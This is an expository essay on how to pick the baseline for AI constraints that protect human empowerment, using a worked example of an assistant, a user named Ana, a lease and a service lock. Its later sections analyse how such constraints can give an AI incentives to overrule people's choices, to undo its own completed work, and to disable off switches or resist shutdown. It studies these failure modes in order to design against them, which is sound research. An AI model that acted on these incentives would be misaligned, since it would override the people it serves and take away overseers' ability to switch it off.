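# Choosing the baseline for measuring loss of human empowerment

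## What the constraint compares

Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions can determine what happens next. Someone who can bring about any of sixteen outcomes has more empowerment than someone who can bring about only two, whatever either of them wants. AI safety researchers have adopted the measure to limit what AI systems do to people. Under such a limit, an assistant may book travel, write software or move boxes around a warehouse, but it must not leave the people it affects with less empowerment. The rule is attractive because the assistant can obey it without knowing anyone's goals. It needs to know only which outcomes a person can bring about.

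The worry behind the rule is that a helpful system can take options away without intending harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a simulated user in small grid worlds and tracked what happened to a second simulated person who shared the space. The second person lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) studied a system that can only give advice. If the advice can recommend anything the person could do anyway, then as more of her behaviour follows it, what she can guarantee by her own choices shrinks or at best stays the same.

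Yang and colleagues compared the trained assistant with a reference assistant, for instance one that acts at random, in the same world with the same people. Oberman compared the advised person with the same person at the outset, acting alone. A different baseline could have changed the size of either loss or turned it into a gain. A rule against reducing empowerment is likewise incomplete until someone specifies the baseline.

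The baseline is the reference state or course of events against which one compares a person's empowerment. It does not express what ought to happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this distinction for research on side effects, where the baseline is used to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to grade performance. A designer who picks a baseline of 3 bits is claiming that the person would have had 3 bits by default, not that 3 bits is a good amount to have. The purpose is to avoid holding the AI responsible for changes it did not cause.

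### Measuring what a person can bring about

The measure comes from the theory of communication. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and the later state of its sensors as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

Empowerment at state s = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state n steps later, and p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses sequence a. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits an observer learns about the actions by seeing the outcome. Because the maximum is taken over every possible p(a), the result depends on how the world responds and not on the agent's habits. It is zero when the agent's actions have no effect on S′. Later work on people and their assistants uses the same formula, but usually defines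 S′ as the state of the world.

Two actions with the same result count once. If only the visible page of a book matters, turning it with the left hand and turning it with the right are a single option. When every action's result is certain, the formula therefore reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out. A person with 16 certain outcomes has log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a person with 8 has 3, so losing one bit always means losing half of the possible outcomes. When results are partly random, the value is lower than this logarithm, and finding the maximum takes a numerical procedure such as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

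Some applied work drops the maximisation. What Yang and colleagues call effective empowerment is the mutual information that a person's behaviour actually produces over the next H steps:

Effective empowerment at state s = I(her next H actions; the state after H steps), starting from s

Capacity measures the influence a person could exercise, and effective empowerment measures the influence she does exercise. Someone with 16 options who picks each equally often scores 4 bits on both. If she settles on one option and picks it every time, her effective empowerment falls to zero, although all 16 options are still available. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves for a closely related quantity that the realised value can never exceed the capacity, and that it is zero for a person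 who pursues a known goal without any randomness. An evaluator who sees only that effective empowerment has dropped therefore cannot tell whether the AI removed options or the person settled on one.

Neither quantity has anything to do with whether people can get what they are after. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, built a measure on that instead. They start from a wide family of possible goals, each of them a set of states of the world, and compute for every goal g the discounted probability C that the person would attain it if she were pursuing it:

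C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s; otherwise γ × the expected value of C(s′, g) at the next state s′ (zero if there is no next state)

Power at state s = log₂ of the sum over all goals g of C(s, g)^ζ

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The exponent ζ is larger than 1 and favours reliable options over uncertain ones; Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural value. A person who can attain any of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. With ζ = 2 and the discount ignored, a person who can attain any of four goals with probability ½ has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, the same as someone who can attain only one goal for sure. The calculation also uses a model of how the person behaves, including her mistakes, whereas channel capacity assumes that she could use the channel perfectly.

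Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case that shows how far capacity and goal-based power can diverge. An assistant can either give a person a board of seven switches that respond freely while everything she might want stays blocked, or freeze the board and make all four of her possible goals attainable. Over three steps, the switches are worth 9 bits of capacity and the attainable goals 3.7 bits. A rule written in terms of capacity would let the assistant block her goals and give her the switches instead. Even in 1,000 randomly drawn environments without such traps, ranking the situations by capacity and ranking them by a score that rises with goal-based power gave an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. A good baseline cannot fix a measure that counts the wrong options, so the baseline and the measure need separate scrutiny.

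### Ana, the lease and the service

Suppose an AI assistant starts work for Ana at time t = 0, when she can bring about any of 16 outcomes for certain. She then has 4 bits of empowerment. If she might want any of these outcomes, capacity and goal-based power give the same figure (ignoring discounting), so the choice of measure doesn't affect the example.

At t = 2 Ana chooses to give up a lease, which halves her options to 8, or 3 bits. The assistant has a task that needs a service until t = 3, and at t = 1 it may enrol Ana in that service. Unless the assistant cancels at t = 3, the service locks half of her remaining options at t = 4. The assistant could also block Ana from giving up the lease. Her level, the number of outcomes open to her at each moment, is as follows.

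| What the assistant does | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Enrols Ana | 4 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Enrols Ana, then cancels | 4 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Enrols Ana, blocks her, then cancels | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

Most people would want the assistant to enrol and then cancel, because it then finishes its task, Ana does as she likes with her lease, and the lock never takes effect. But Ana's final empowerment is highest when the assistant overrules her. Higher final empowerment therefore doesn't prove that she was treated better, and a sensible rule has to account for why 3 bits can be acceptable here when 2 bits cannot.

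### Constraint or penalty

Write E for Ana's actual level at some moment and B for her level under the baseline at the same moment. The rule can take the form of a hard constraint,

E ≥ B − ε at every step,

where ε is a tolerance in bits. Or it can enter the AI's reward as a penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × max(B − E, 0)

The penalty follows a general pattern for all side effects, set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). The agent receives the task reward minus β times a measure of how far the present state deviates from the baseline state. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), most proposals in the field fit this pattern, which lets a designer study the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight β separately.

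A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint. Suppose the baseline is the level Ana would have if the assistant did nothing, so that B = 3 at t = 4. Enrolling her and never cancelling leaves her 1 bit below that baseline. A constraint with ε = 0.5 rules this out however much reward the assistant would gain. A single penalty with β = 5 subtracts 5 units of reward for the missing bit, so it rules this out only while the gain from leaving the service in place stays below 5 units.

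Krakovna and colleagues preferred the penalty because of that flexibility. An AI constrained never to make the starting state unreachable could not cook an omelette, however large the reward, because nobody can put an egg back together. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also uses a penalty, and loosely interprets its weight, β, as the designer's belief about how badly wrong the task reward might be. On that reading, β determines how much task reward the AI should give up to protect against such an error. The argument for a penalty is weaker when the AI can trade away a person's freedom of action, because the designer chooses β and someone else bears the loss.

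A badly chosen baseline can do more damage in a strict constraint than in a penalty. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could require long-term human power never to decrease, or never to fall below its starting level, but they warn that such a requirement may be impossible to satisfy. Once Ana has given up the lease, for example, nothing the assistant can do will bring her back to 4 bits, so an assistant required to keep her there can comply only by stopping her beforehand. A penalty works better once the lease is gone, because if every action leaves her short by the same bit, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every option and doesn't affect the choice among them.

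Because the tolerance is measured in bits, ε = 1 lets the AI remove half of a person's available outcomes, however many she has. That could mean losing 500 outcomes out of 1,000, or one out of two, which would leave her with no choice.

### What a baseline is made of

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists three things an AI needs to judge its own impact: a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The default world is the baseline, and specifying one takes four decisions.

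The designer first fixes the branch point, the moment when the comparison world departs from what actually happened. This may be at deployment or just before the AI's latest action. The designer then chooses a reference policy, which determines what the AI does in the comparison world. The usual choice is the no-op, in which a deployed AI does nothing for one time step, though this can cause harm if, for example, the AI is steering a car on a motorway. The designer must also decide whether the person repeats what she actually did or responds to the changed circumstances. The last choice is the horizon, or how far ahead to look. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, observed that empowerment can jump with the arbitrary choice of horizon. In Ana's case, if the assistant enrols her at t = 1 and does nothing more, the comparison shows no effect with a horizon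 of two steps but a loss of one bit with a horizon of three.

Four ways of making these decisions dominate the discussion.

- The starting-state baseline is the person's situation when the AI was deployed, held fixed. For Ana it stays at 4 bits for ever.
- The initial inaction baseline is what the situation would be now if the AI had done nothing since it was deployed. For Ana it is 4 bits until she gives up the lease and 3 bits afterwards.
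- The stepwise inaction baseline is what the situation would be now if the AI had done nothing instead of its last action. It moves with events, because everything the AI did earlier stays in the comparison world.
- The absence baseline is what the situation would be if the AI had never been deployed and people had known it was not there.

The absence baseline and the initial inaction baseline look alike, and some of the literature uses one word for both. Lindner and colleagues distinguish them because the mere presence of an AI can influence its surroundings. If Ana gave up the lease because she expected the assistant to find her something better, having an idle assistant would lead to a different outcome from having none. Oberman's comparison with the unadvised person belongs with the absence baseline. He concedes that it has a weakness, because the baseline stays fixed while the skills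 of a person who relies on advice fade from disuse. The first of Heitzig and Potham's two suggested constraints, that power must never decrease, corresponds to the previous-level baseline, which is the person's level one step earlier and is closely related to the starting-state baseline.

Turner and colleagues described what a designer assumes in choosing each of the first three baselines. A designer who compares with the starting state assumes that the world was already well arranged when the AI arrived. One who compares with inaction since the start assumes that processes under way at that time would have arranged it well. One who compares with inaction at each step assumes that such processes, which include the people around the AI, keep rearranging the world in response to what the AI does. In their paper, "well arranged" means suited to the goal the designers really had in mind, and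 Turner kept this interpretation in his dissertation three years later.

On this reading, a designer can check before deployment whether each baseline's assumption fits a person's options. Ana is about to leave a lease, so she did not mean to keep her arrangements at t = 0, and her own choice breaks the assumption behind the starting-state baseline. The assumption behind initial inaction fits her well as long as she lives as she would have with an idle assistant. Once she plans around what the assistant does, only the stepwise comparison includes her new plans in the default. That default also includes the consequences of everything the assistant has already done to her, which is much harder to accept than including her plans.

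### From the AI's options to the person's

These baselines grew up around measures of what the AI itself can do. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability. For any state x, let R(s; x) be how easily the AI can get from s to x: 1 if it is already there, less the longer the journey, 0 if there is no way. The deviation is then the average loss of reachability,

average over all states x of max(R(baseline state; x) − R(current state; x), 0).

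Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. They gave the AI a set of auxiliary reward functions, drawn at random in their experiments, and measured the change in how much of each it could attain. With V(s; r) for the most that the AI could collect of reward r from state s, the deviation in attainable utility is

average over all reward functions r of |V(baseline state; r) − V(current state; r)|.

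The second formula uses rewards instead of states, and it also treats gains differently. Relative reachability uses a decrease-only difference, which counts only losses, while attainable utility uses an absolute difference, which counts both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can combine either kind of difference with either measure.

Heitzig and Potham note that both measures take the AI's perspective and leave out human capability. When the measures are applied to a person instead, the formula looks for the person's best plan and treats the AI as part of her surroundings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore average over the AI's behaviour before they compute the person's capacity, so the same physical situation can give her more or fewer bits depending on what the AI will do next. Some of Ana's 16 outcomes might be things the assistant would do at her request.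 If the baseline assumes that it ignores every request, those outcomes aren't counted and the rule becomes easier to satisfy.

Ana is also both the subject of the measurement and a cause of changes in it. When the concern is a vase, everything apart from the AI is environment, and the only question is whether the environment would have broken the vase anyway. But Ana may lower her own empowerment on purpose, and she may do so because of something the AI did.

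Reachability is too coarse a measure for a person. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable because other people or outside forces bring it about, even when the person's own actions no longer affect it. Her empowerment would then fall while the number of reachable states stayed the same.

The argument for the absolute difference changes as well. Turner and colleagues adopted it because an AI might predict that it will be switched off if it does nothing. Hiding would let the AI keep abilities it would otherwise lose, and a decrease-only difference would not penalize this because it ignores gains. When the constraint measures the person's abilities instead, a decrease-only difference can penalize hiding. If she could have switched the AI off, making that impossible takes an option away from her, which counts as a decrease.

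Gains in the person's options raise a different problem. In Ana's fourth scenario, the assistant enrols her, blocks her and cancels, which leaves her with 4 bits, compared with 3 if it had done nothing. A decrease-only difference gives no penalty for this. An absolute difference gives a penalty of 1 bit, but it would give the same penalty for a language lesson that doubled her options. The decrease-only difference is the natural choice for a rule against disempowerment, since few people object to new options, but some other part of the rule then has to address the assistant's interference with Ana.

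### Three tests for a baseline

Any baseline can be tested on a delayed effect, a loss that appears some steps after the action that causes it. Krakovna and colleagues use the case of a robot that sets a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it falls off the end, the robot is doing something else. Enrolling Ana at t = 1 also has a delayed effect, since her level does not change until t = 4. The standard remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a given state if the AI does nothing from then on. A baseline handles Ana's case if, at some point, it counts the bit she loses to the lock against the assistant.

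Offsetting happens when the AI undoes an effect of its own earlier action to return to the baseline. It can be good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back to break because it would have broken without the robot. They contrast this with a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and then shuts it so that the wind does not knock anything over. The first robot undoes the result that made its task worth doing, while the second undoes something it did only as a means to an end. Ana's enrolment was also a means, so cancelling it is good offsetting, and a baseline should give the assistant a reason to do it.

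The last test is whether a baseline rewards an AI for interference, which means preventing a change that the person would have caused anyway. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' small worlds, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and an AI with the wrong baseline takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. Ana's lease is a similar case, and a baseline should give the assistant nothing to gain by blocking her.

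The tests conflict. To hold the assistant responsible for a lock at t = 4, the comparison has to include what the assistant did at t = 1. But such a comparison also counts each proper result of the assistant's work as a departure from the baseline for as long as that result lasts.

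## Comparing with the person's level at the start

Two of the baselines, the starting state and the previous level, need no prediction of what would have happened otherwise. With E(t) for Ana's level at step t and no tolerance, the two constraints are

E(t) ≥ E(0) for the starting-state baseline,

E(t) ≥ E(t − 1) for the previous-level baseline.

The second constraint is stricter. If Ana's level never falls, it cannot end up below where it began. But her level could rise to 5 bits and drop back to 4, which would break the second constraint without breaking the first.

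### The case for a recorded level

An evaluator can record Ana's level on the first day and measure it again later. Both measurements need a model of what her actions could achieve, but neither needs a forecast of what would have happened if the assistant had behaved differently. This makes the result hard to dispute, because a developer whose product left Ana with fewer options cannot answer that she would have lost them anyway. A biased forecast cannot lower the standard either. An assistant that predicts the baseline itself could exaggerate how much Ana would have lost without it, and then reduce her options further while still meeting the standard. It cannot change a figure that someone recorded before it started.

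There is also a reason to protect the person's situation on the first day. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start by observing that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In small demonstration worlds, their algorithm used the initial state to infer which side effects a robot should avoid and how people wanted things organised. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued similarly that a random change to such surroundings is more likely to be very bad than very good. Lindner and colleagues therefore see penalizing large changes to the present state as a coarse substitute for a full list of what an AI should leave alone. The argument also applies to a person's options, since Ana acquired most of hers on purpose.

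Comparing with a recorded level also detects delayed effects, but only once they occur. Enrolling Ana at t = 1 leads to a lock that shows up as a missing bit at t = 4, and it would show up the same way if it took forty steps. This requires no inaction rollout, though an assistant must still look ahead to cancel the service in time.

With a decrease-only difference, neither baseline rewards the assistant for undoing the good it has done. Suppose it obtains a permit for Ana that raises her from 4 bits to 5. Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty is zero whether the assistant keeps or cancels the permit. Under the previous-level baseline, cancelling it incurs a penalty of one bit. With an absolute difference, the starting-state baseline would penalize the extra bit, and the assistant could remove that penalty by cancelling the permit.

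### Ana's four scenarios

The table applies both baselines to the scenarios, counting only losses. The middle columns give the gap from 4 bits, first at t = 4 alone and then summed over all steps. The last column sums the drops from one step to the next.

| What the assistant does | Below the start at t = 4 | Below the start, summed over steps | Sum of step-to-step drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |
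| Enrols Ana | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Enrols Ana, then cancels | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Enrols Ana, blocks her, then cancels | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only the assistant that stops Ana from giving up her lease satisfies either constraint. An assistant that does nothing violates both at t = 2 because Ana chooses to give up the lease. Both baselines rank cancelling the service above leaving it in place, but neither distinguishes the bit that Ana gave up from the bit that the lock removed.

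Replacing the constraint with a penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose the assistant loses 5 units of reward for every missing bit at every step. Under the starting-state baseline, cancelling the service reduces its total penalty up to t = 4 by 5 units, while blocking Ana reduces it by 15, because her missing bit is penalized again at each step. Under the previous-level baseline, each drop is penalized only once, so blocking her reduces the penalty by only 5 units, however long she would have lived without the lease. This weakens the incentive to overrule her, but the assistant still gets more reward by doing so.

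### Interference and the frozen life

Amodei and colleagues recognised this incentive early. They called it very naive to penalise an AI for the distance between the present state and the initial one, because the AI would then resist every other source of change, including the natural course of events and the actions of other agents. Turner observes that such a baseline can penalise the AI even for the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues called the AI's resistance to such changes "interference", and their AI that takes sushi away from a diner is the standard demonstration.

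Naiff and Goel set aside the starting-state baseline because the stagnation it would impose does not seem desirable in the real world. This objection is especially strong for empowerment, because people often give up options to get something in return. Someone who trains as a surgeon gives up most other careers, and someone who buys a house gives up many other uses of the money. An AI that must keep people at the level of empowerment they had before such choices has to discourage those choices or make up for the lost options.

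That last possibility weakens the objection a little, because a rule about empowerment fixes how many outcomes a person can bring about but not which ones. Ana could give up the lease and remain at 4 bits if she gained eight other options at the same moment. But the assistant could then comply by giving her eight options she has no use for. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem when they considered penalizing an AI for reducing its own empowerment. An AI that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might keep the same empowerment and so avoid any penalty for the loss of the sushi. A rule that fixes Ana's total can therefore interfere with her choices and still fail to protect the options she cares about.

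*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a recent paper on attainable utility, compares each action with a designated baseline action in the same situation rather than with the starting state, so the AI is not penalized for changes that were complete before it acted.

### Losses that no action can prevent

Either constraint may turn out to be infeasible, as Heitzig and Potham warned, so that nothing the AI could do would satisfy it.

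The measure they had in mind, long-term power or L, covers everyone the AI affects, all future steps and all the ways in which events might turn out. For one person, and with their adjustable parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, it comes to

L = −log₂ of the expected sum, over all future steps k, of γ^k × 2^(−her power in bits at step k)

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. Because L looks forward, one might hope that it already allows for losses that everybody can foresee. It does so only in part. Suppose the assistant does nothing and correctly predicts from the start that Ana will have 4 bits for two steps and 3 bits from then on. With γ = 0.9, L is −0.18 at the start and −0.32 once she has given up the lease. The first figure includes two steps at 4 bits, which are over by the time of the second. An entirely predictable decline therefore breaks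 both constraints.

Ageing is the clearest case in which the constraint is infeasible, leaving the AI with no permitted action. A man with 4 bits at seventy may have 3 at eighty-five whatever his assistant does, because illness has halved what he can bring about. Accidents can have the same effect more slowly. If a person has a 1 per cent chance each month of an accident that permanently removes some of their options, the chance of at least one such accident within ten years is about 70 per cent. A freely made commitment such as Ana's is different because the AI can satisfy the constraint by preventing the commitment, which nobody should want it to do.

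A designer then has to say what the AI should do when it cannot comply. The obvious instruction, to keep the shortfall as small as possible, gives the AI a reason to interfere long before the loss. It might discourage the man from cycling at seventy-two because a fall could reduce his options, even though the risk is his to take.

Adding a tolerance of 1 bit to the starting-state constraint gives the right answer in all three cases, but only because Ana herself gave up exactly 1 bit. The constraint then requires her to keep at least 3 bits, so it allows the assistant to do nothing or to enrol her and cancel, and it forbids leaving the lock in place. If she had kept her lease, the lock would have taken her from 4 bits to 3, and the same tolerance would have allowed it. In effect, the assistant may use whatever part of the tolerance Ana does not. A tolerance is even more dangerous under the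 previous-level baseline, because it resets at each step. At 1 bit per step, Ana could go from 16 outcomes to one in four steps without the constraint being violated.

Heitzig and Potham also give a constraint that allows for recovery. It permits an action if the expected future after it is at least as good as one in which aggregate power stays at its present level forever, so a temporary loss is acceptable when later gains make up for it. At t = 1 the constraint still rules out every course of action that lets Ana give up her lease, because a permanent 3 bits is worse than a permanent 4. Once she has given it up, the standard drops to 3 bits and the assistant can comply again.

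The previous-level baseline adjusts in the same way, which benefits the assistant as well as Ana. If the lock takes effect at t = 4, the standard at t = 5 is 2 bits, so the rule no longer gives the assistant any reason to repair the damage. Under the starting-state baseline, the assistant has a reason to repair it for as long as Ana is below 4 bits, but it also has a reason to reverse her own decision.

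### Switching the AI off

A person's earlier level may include help from the AI itself, which matters when someone wants to switch it off. Suppose Ana keeps her lease and the assistant's help raises her from 4 bits to 5. Switching it off returns her to 4 bits, which violates the previous-level constraint. It still satisfies the starting-state constraint, but would violate that too if her skills had faded since the start, or if some of her original 16 outcomes were things the assistant did at her request. An AI that obeys either constraint has a reason to resist being switched off when this would violate the constraint, even if it places no value on its own survival.

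Turner described a version of this problem for measures of the AI's own abilities. In the comments on Krakovna's research forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), someone suggested comparing the result of each action with the current state. Turner liked the idea but replied that it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. An AI that lets someone switch it off loses nearly everything it could have attained by continuing to run, so accepting shutdown brings a large penalty.

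Experiments have given mixed results on whether a starting-state baseline leads an AI to resist shutdown. In one of Turner's small worlds, the episode ends early unless the AI disables an off switch within its first two steps. His starting-state variant disabled the switch unless the weight on the penalty exceeded 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' test with the same kind of switch, the AI left it alone under every penalty that used the starting state, which they suggest was because disabling it is irreversible. The way a simulation represents shutdown may also affect the results. Their findings for a different baseline did not hold in a world where interruption leaves the AI stuck instead of ending the episode. If the episode ends at shutdown, the AI receives no penalty for what comes afterwards. Ana's life, however, continues after the assistant is shut down. A rule that ignored her level from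 then on would remove the assistant's reason to resist shutdown, but it would also let the assistant leave her dependent on it.

Heitzig and Potham analyse the question for human power directly. In their Proposition 10, a robot decides whether to leave each of two buttons working, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and fewer, x, while it is not. Each working button adds one bit, because it gives her one more yes-or-no choice. The robot expects her to pause it with probability p at any step and to destroy it with probability q. For most values of these numbers, a robot that maximizes L disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, unless p, q or the gap y − x is too large.

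When x and y are both large, leaving the pause button on beats disabling both buttons if

p × γ × (y − x) < 1.

The robot weighs one extra bit at every step against the loss of y − x bits whenever she pauses it. With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, Heitzig and Potham's simulation puts the limit at about p = 1/11. Their formula gives a much lower limit for the destroy button, because destruction loses the ten bits permanently. If she pauses the robot one step in twenty, it leaves the destroy button on only when her chance of using it is below roughly one in a thousand per step.

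The proposition concerns a robot that maximizes power. A strict constraint is worse in this respect, because a maximizing robot can accept an occasional pause in return for the bit that the button adds, but a robot under the previous-level constraint cannot. While only the pause button works, the person has 101 bits. Her total drops to 91 if she presses the button and to 100 if the robot disables it, and either drop breaches the constraint. The robot can be sure of complying only if it never enables the button.

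A designer can reduce the conflict by narrowing the gap between what the person can do with and without the AI. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may stop working at any step, temporarily or for good, which should discourage it from making people depend on it. If the gap in their example were 2 bits instead of 10, the inequality would favour keeping the pause button even for a person who used it half the time.

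### When a fixed reference is still right

A guaranteed minimum is a fixed reference that does not depend on where the person started. A public body might require that no automated system leave a claimant with fewer than two real options, or 1 bit. People can give up options above that level without lowering the minimum. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives graded protection to a person's last bit, which they connect with minimal individual rights. With their inequality parameter set to 3, no gain to seven people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking an eighth person from 1 bit to none.

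A minimum cannot replace the other baselines, because it does not count losses above it. If Ana's minimum were 2 bits, the assistant could leave the lock in place. The AI would also still interfere if someone with exactly the minimum wanted to give up an option. The person should be able to reach the minimum with the AI switched off, or shutting it down will leave them below it. In the button example, the minimum should therefore be no more than 90 bits.

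The starting state is also a sound baseline for short tasks in which only the AI causes change, and Krakovna and colleagues report that it works well under that condition. If an assistant reorganises Ana's files overnight and nobody else, including Ana, touches them, her options the evening before are the same as they would have been the next morning had the assistant done nothing. A before-and-after check then gives the same result as one based on a forecast, with less work. But the check has to come late enough to catch delayed effects, and a longer wait leaves more time for Ana or anything else to change her options.

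## Comparing with an AI that has done nothing since the start

A fixed reference fails once something other than the AI changes a person's options. The initial inaction baseline deals with this by letting the reference change too. An evaluator applies it in three steps:

1. Copy the world, in a model, as it stood when the assistant started work.
2. Run the copy forward with the assistant taking a no-op at every step, while Ana and everyone else carry on.
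3. Compare Ana's actual level with her level in the copy at the same time step.

Write B(t) for her level in the copy. With no tolerance, the constraint is

E(t) ≥ B(t) at every step t.

Lindner and colleagues credit the idea to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), which compares a world where the AI is switched on with one where it is never switched on. Krakovna and colleagues used the version described here, in which the AI is present but idle.

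In Ana's case, the copy has 4 bits of empowerment until she gives up the lease at t = 2, and 3 bits from then on.

| What the assistant does | Ana's level at t = 4 | Level in the copy at t = 4 | Loss at t = 4 | Absolute gap, summed over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Enrols Ana | 2 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Enrols Ana, then cancels | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
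| Enrols Ana, blocks her, then cancels | 4 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Ana gives up the lease in both worlds, so her decision no longer counts against the assistant. The lock exists only in the actual world, so it counts as a missing bit at t = 4 and at every later step, which gives the assistant a reason to cancel in time. Blocking Ana was the only way to satisfy a constraint based on her starting level. With this baseline, blocking her scores no better than cancelling, and it incurs a 3-bit penalty if the score counts gains as well as losses.

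The constraint can also be met at the start, because an assistant that never acts matches the copy. The man whose illness halves his options by age eighty-five loses them in the copy too, so the constraint gives no reason to keep him off his bicycle. Switching the assistant off is also less likely to break the constraint. If its help had raised Ana from 4 bits to 5 and shutdown returned her to 4, she would still have as much as in the copy. Shutdown breaks the constraint only if relying on the assistant has left her less able to manage alone than she would be in the copy.

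As with a recorded level, the comparison has to last long enough to catch delayed effects. If the assistant's work ends at t = 3, the evaluator must run both worlds for another step to find the lock.

### Why interference gains nothing

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), proves a general result of this kind. In their view, side effects matter because someone may later want the AI to do something else in the same surroundings. Their method therefore adds to the task reward a second reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. Each possible task is to reach one state of the world, and a task that would take n steps is worth γ^n, with γ a little below 1. For a rule about Ana, the future tasks become outcomes she might want, and n becomes the number of steps she would need to reach one.

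The extra reward by itself leads the AI to interfere. In the paper's simplest example, the world changes irreversibly from one state to another unless the AI prevents it. The AI does better by preventing the change unless the second state is much more likely than the first to be the goal of the future task (at least 100 times as likely when γ = 0.99).

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues run a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the beginning for the same number of steps. A hypothetical reference agent then sets out from the resulting state towards the same future goal, and the AI earns the reward only once both have arrived. If the AI needs n steps and the reference agent n′, the task is worth

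γ^max(n, n′).

A goal that is out of reach in the copy is therefore worth nothing, even if the AI could easily reach it in the actual world.

An interference incentive exists, on their definition, if some other behaviour would earn more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero. Their Proposition 2 shows that in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, there is no such behaviour. Since max(n, n′) is at least n′ and γ is below 1,

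γ^max(n, n′) ≤ γ^n′

for every future task at every step. The right-hand side is what the AI would earn by following the baseline policy, because the two worlds would then coincide and n would equal n′. Summing over tasks and steps preserves the inequality. The argument needs a reference that follows the same path whatever the AI does, and a copy made at deployment provides one.

If the penalty is on Ana's total in bits, an idle assistant keeps her level equal to the level in the copy, so its penalty is zero at every step, the lowest possible. This argument and the previous one both leave out the task reward. An assistant with a task might still interfere to avoid a penalty for something else it does.

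Chance events are another problem, because they alone can make the copy differ from the actual world. Krakovna and colleagues would want the same chance events to happen in both worlds, but they do not know how to arrange this outside a simulator.

### Good and bad offsetting

The initial inaction baseline rewards the assistant for cancelling the service, which offsets its own earlier action, because the copy made at t = 0 never contains the lock. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the coming lock is part of the default once Ana has been enrolled, so the assistant has no reason to cancel, just as the shopping robot has no reason to shut the front door behind it. In the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues regarded offsetting as a defect and preferred the stepwise baseline, which gives no incentive for it. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended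 the initial baseline instead.

The same feature can make the assistant undo the work it was asked to do. Suppose its task is to obtain the permit that doubles Ana's options, and it succeeds at t = 1. She then has 5 bits, or 4 once she has given up the lease, which is one bit more than in the copy. With an absolute-difference penalty and β = 5, the assistant loses 5 units of reward at every step for as long as the permit lasts. If completing the task earns a single reward of 30 units, the assistant has 10 units left at t = 4 if it keeps the permit, and 25 if it surrenders the permit at t = 2. By t = 6, the penalties for keeping the permit cancel the whole reward.

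A decrease-only difference solves this case, because the permit is a gain. It doesn't help when the task removes options. If Ana asks the assistant to sell her car, the sale may reduce her empowerment by half a bit. With an idle assistant she would still have the car, so the loss counts at every step, and the assistant has a reason to buy the car back after collecting its reward.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this by changing the task reward and leaving the baseline alone. The designer rewards the AI in every state where the task remains done, instead of once for completing it. Suppose the assistant gets r units of reward at each step while Ana holds the permit. Keeping the permit then yields a net r − 5 units per step, and surrendering it yields zero, so the assistant keeps it if r is above 5. In general, the reward per step must exceed β times the gap that the finished task creates.

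Krakovna explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. The designer uses the task reward to specify what the AI should do and the impact measure to specify what it should avoid. Making certain results of the task last is part of what the AI should do, so it seems fair to expect the task reward to cover them.

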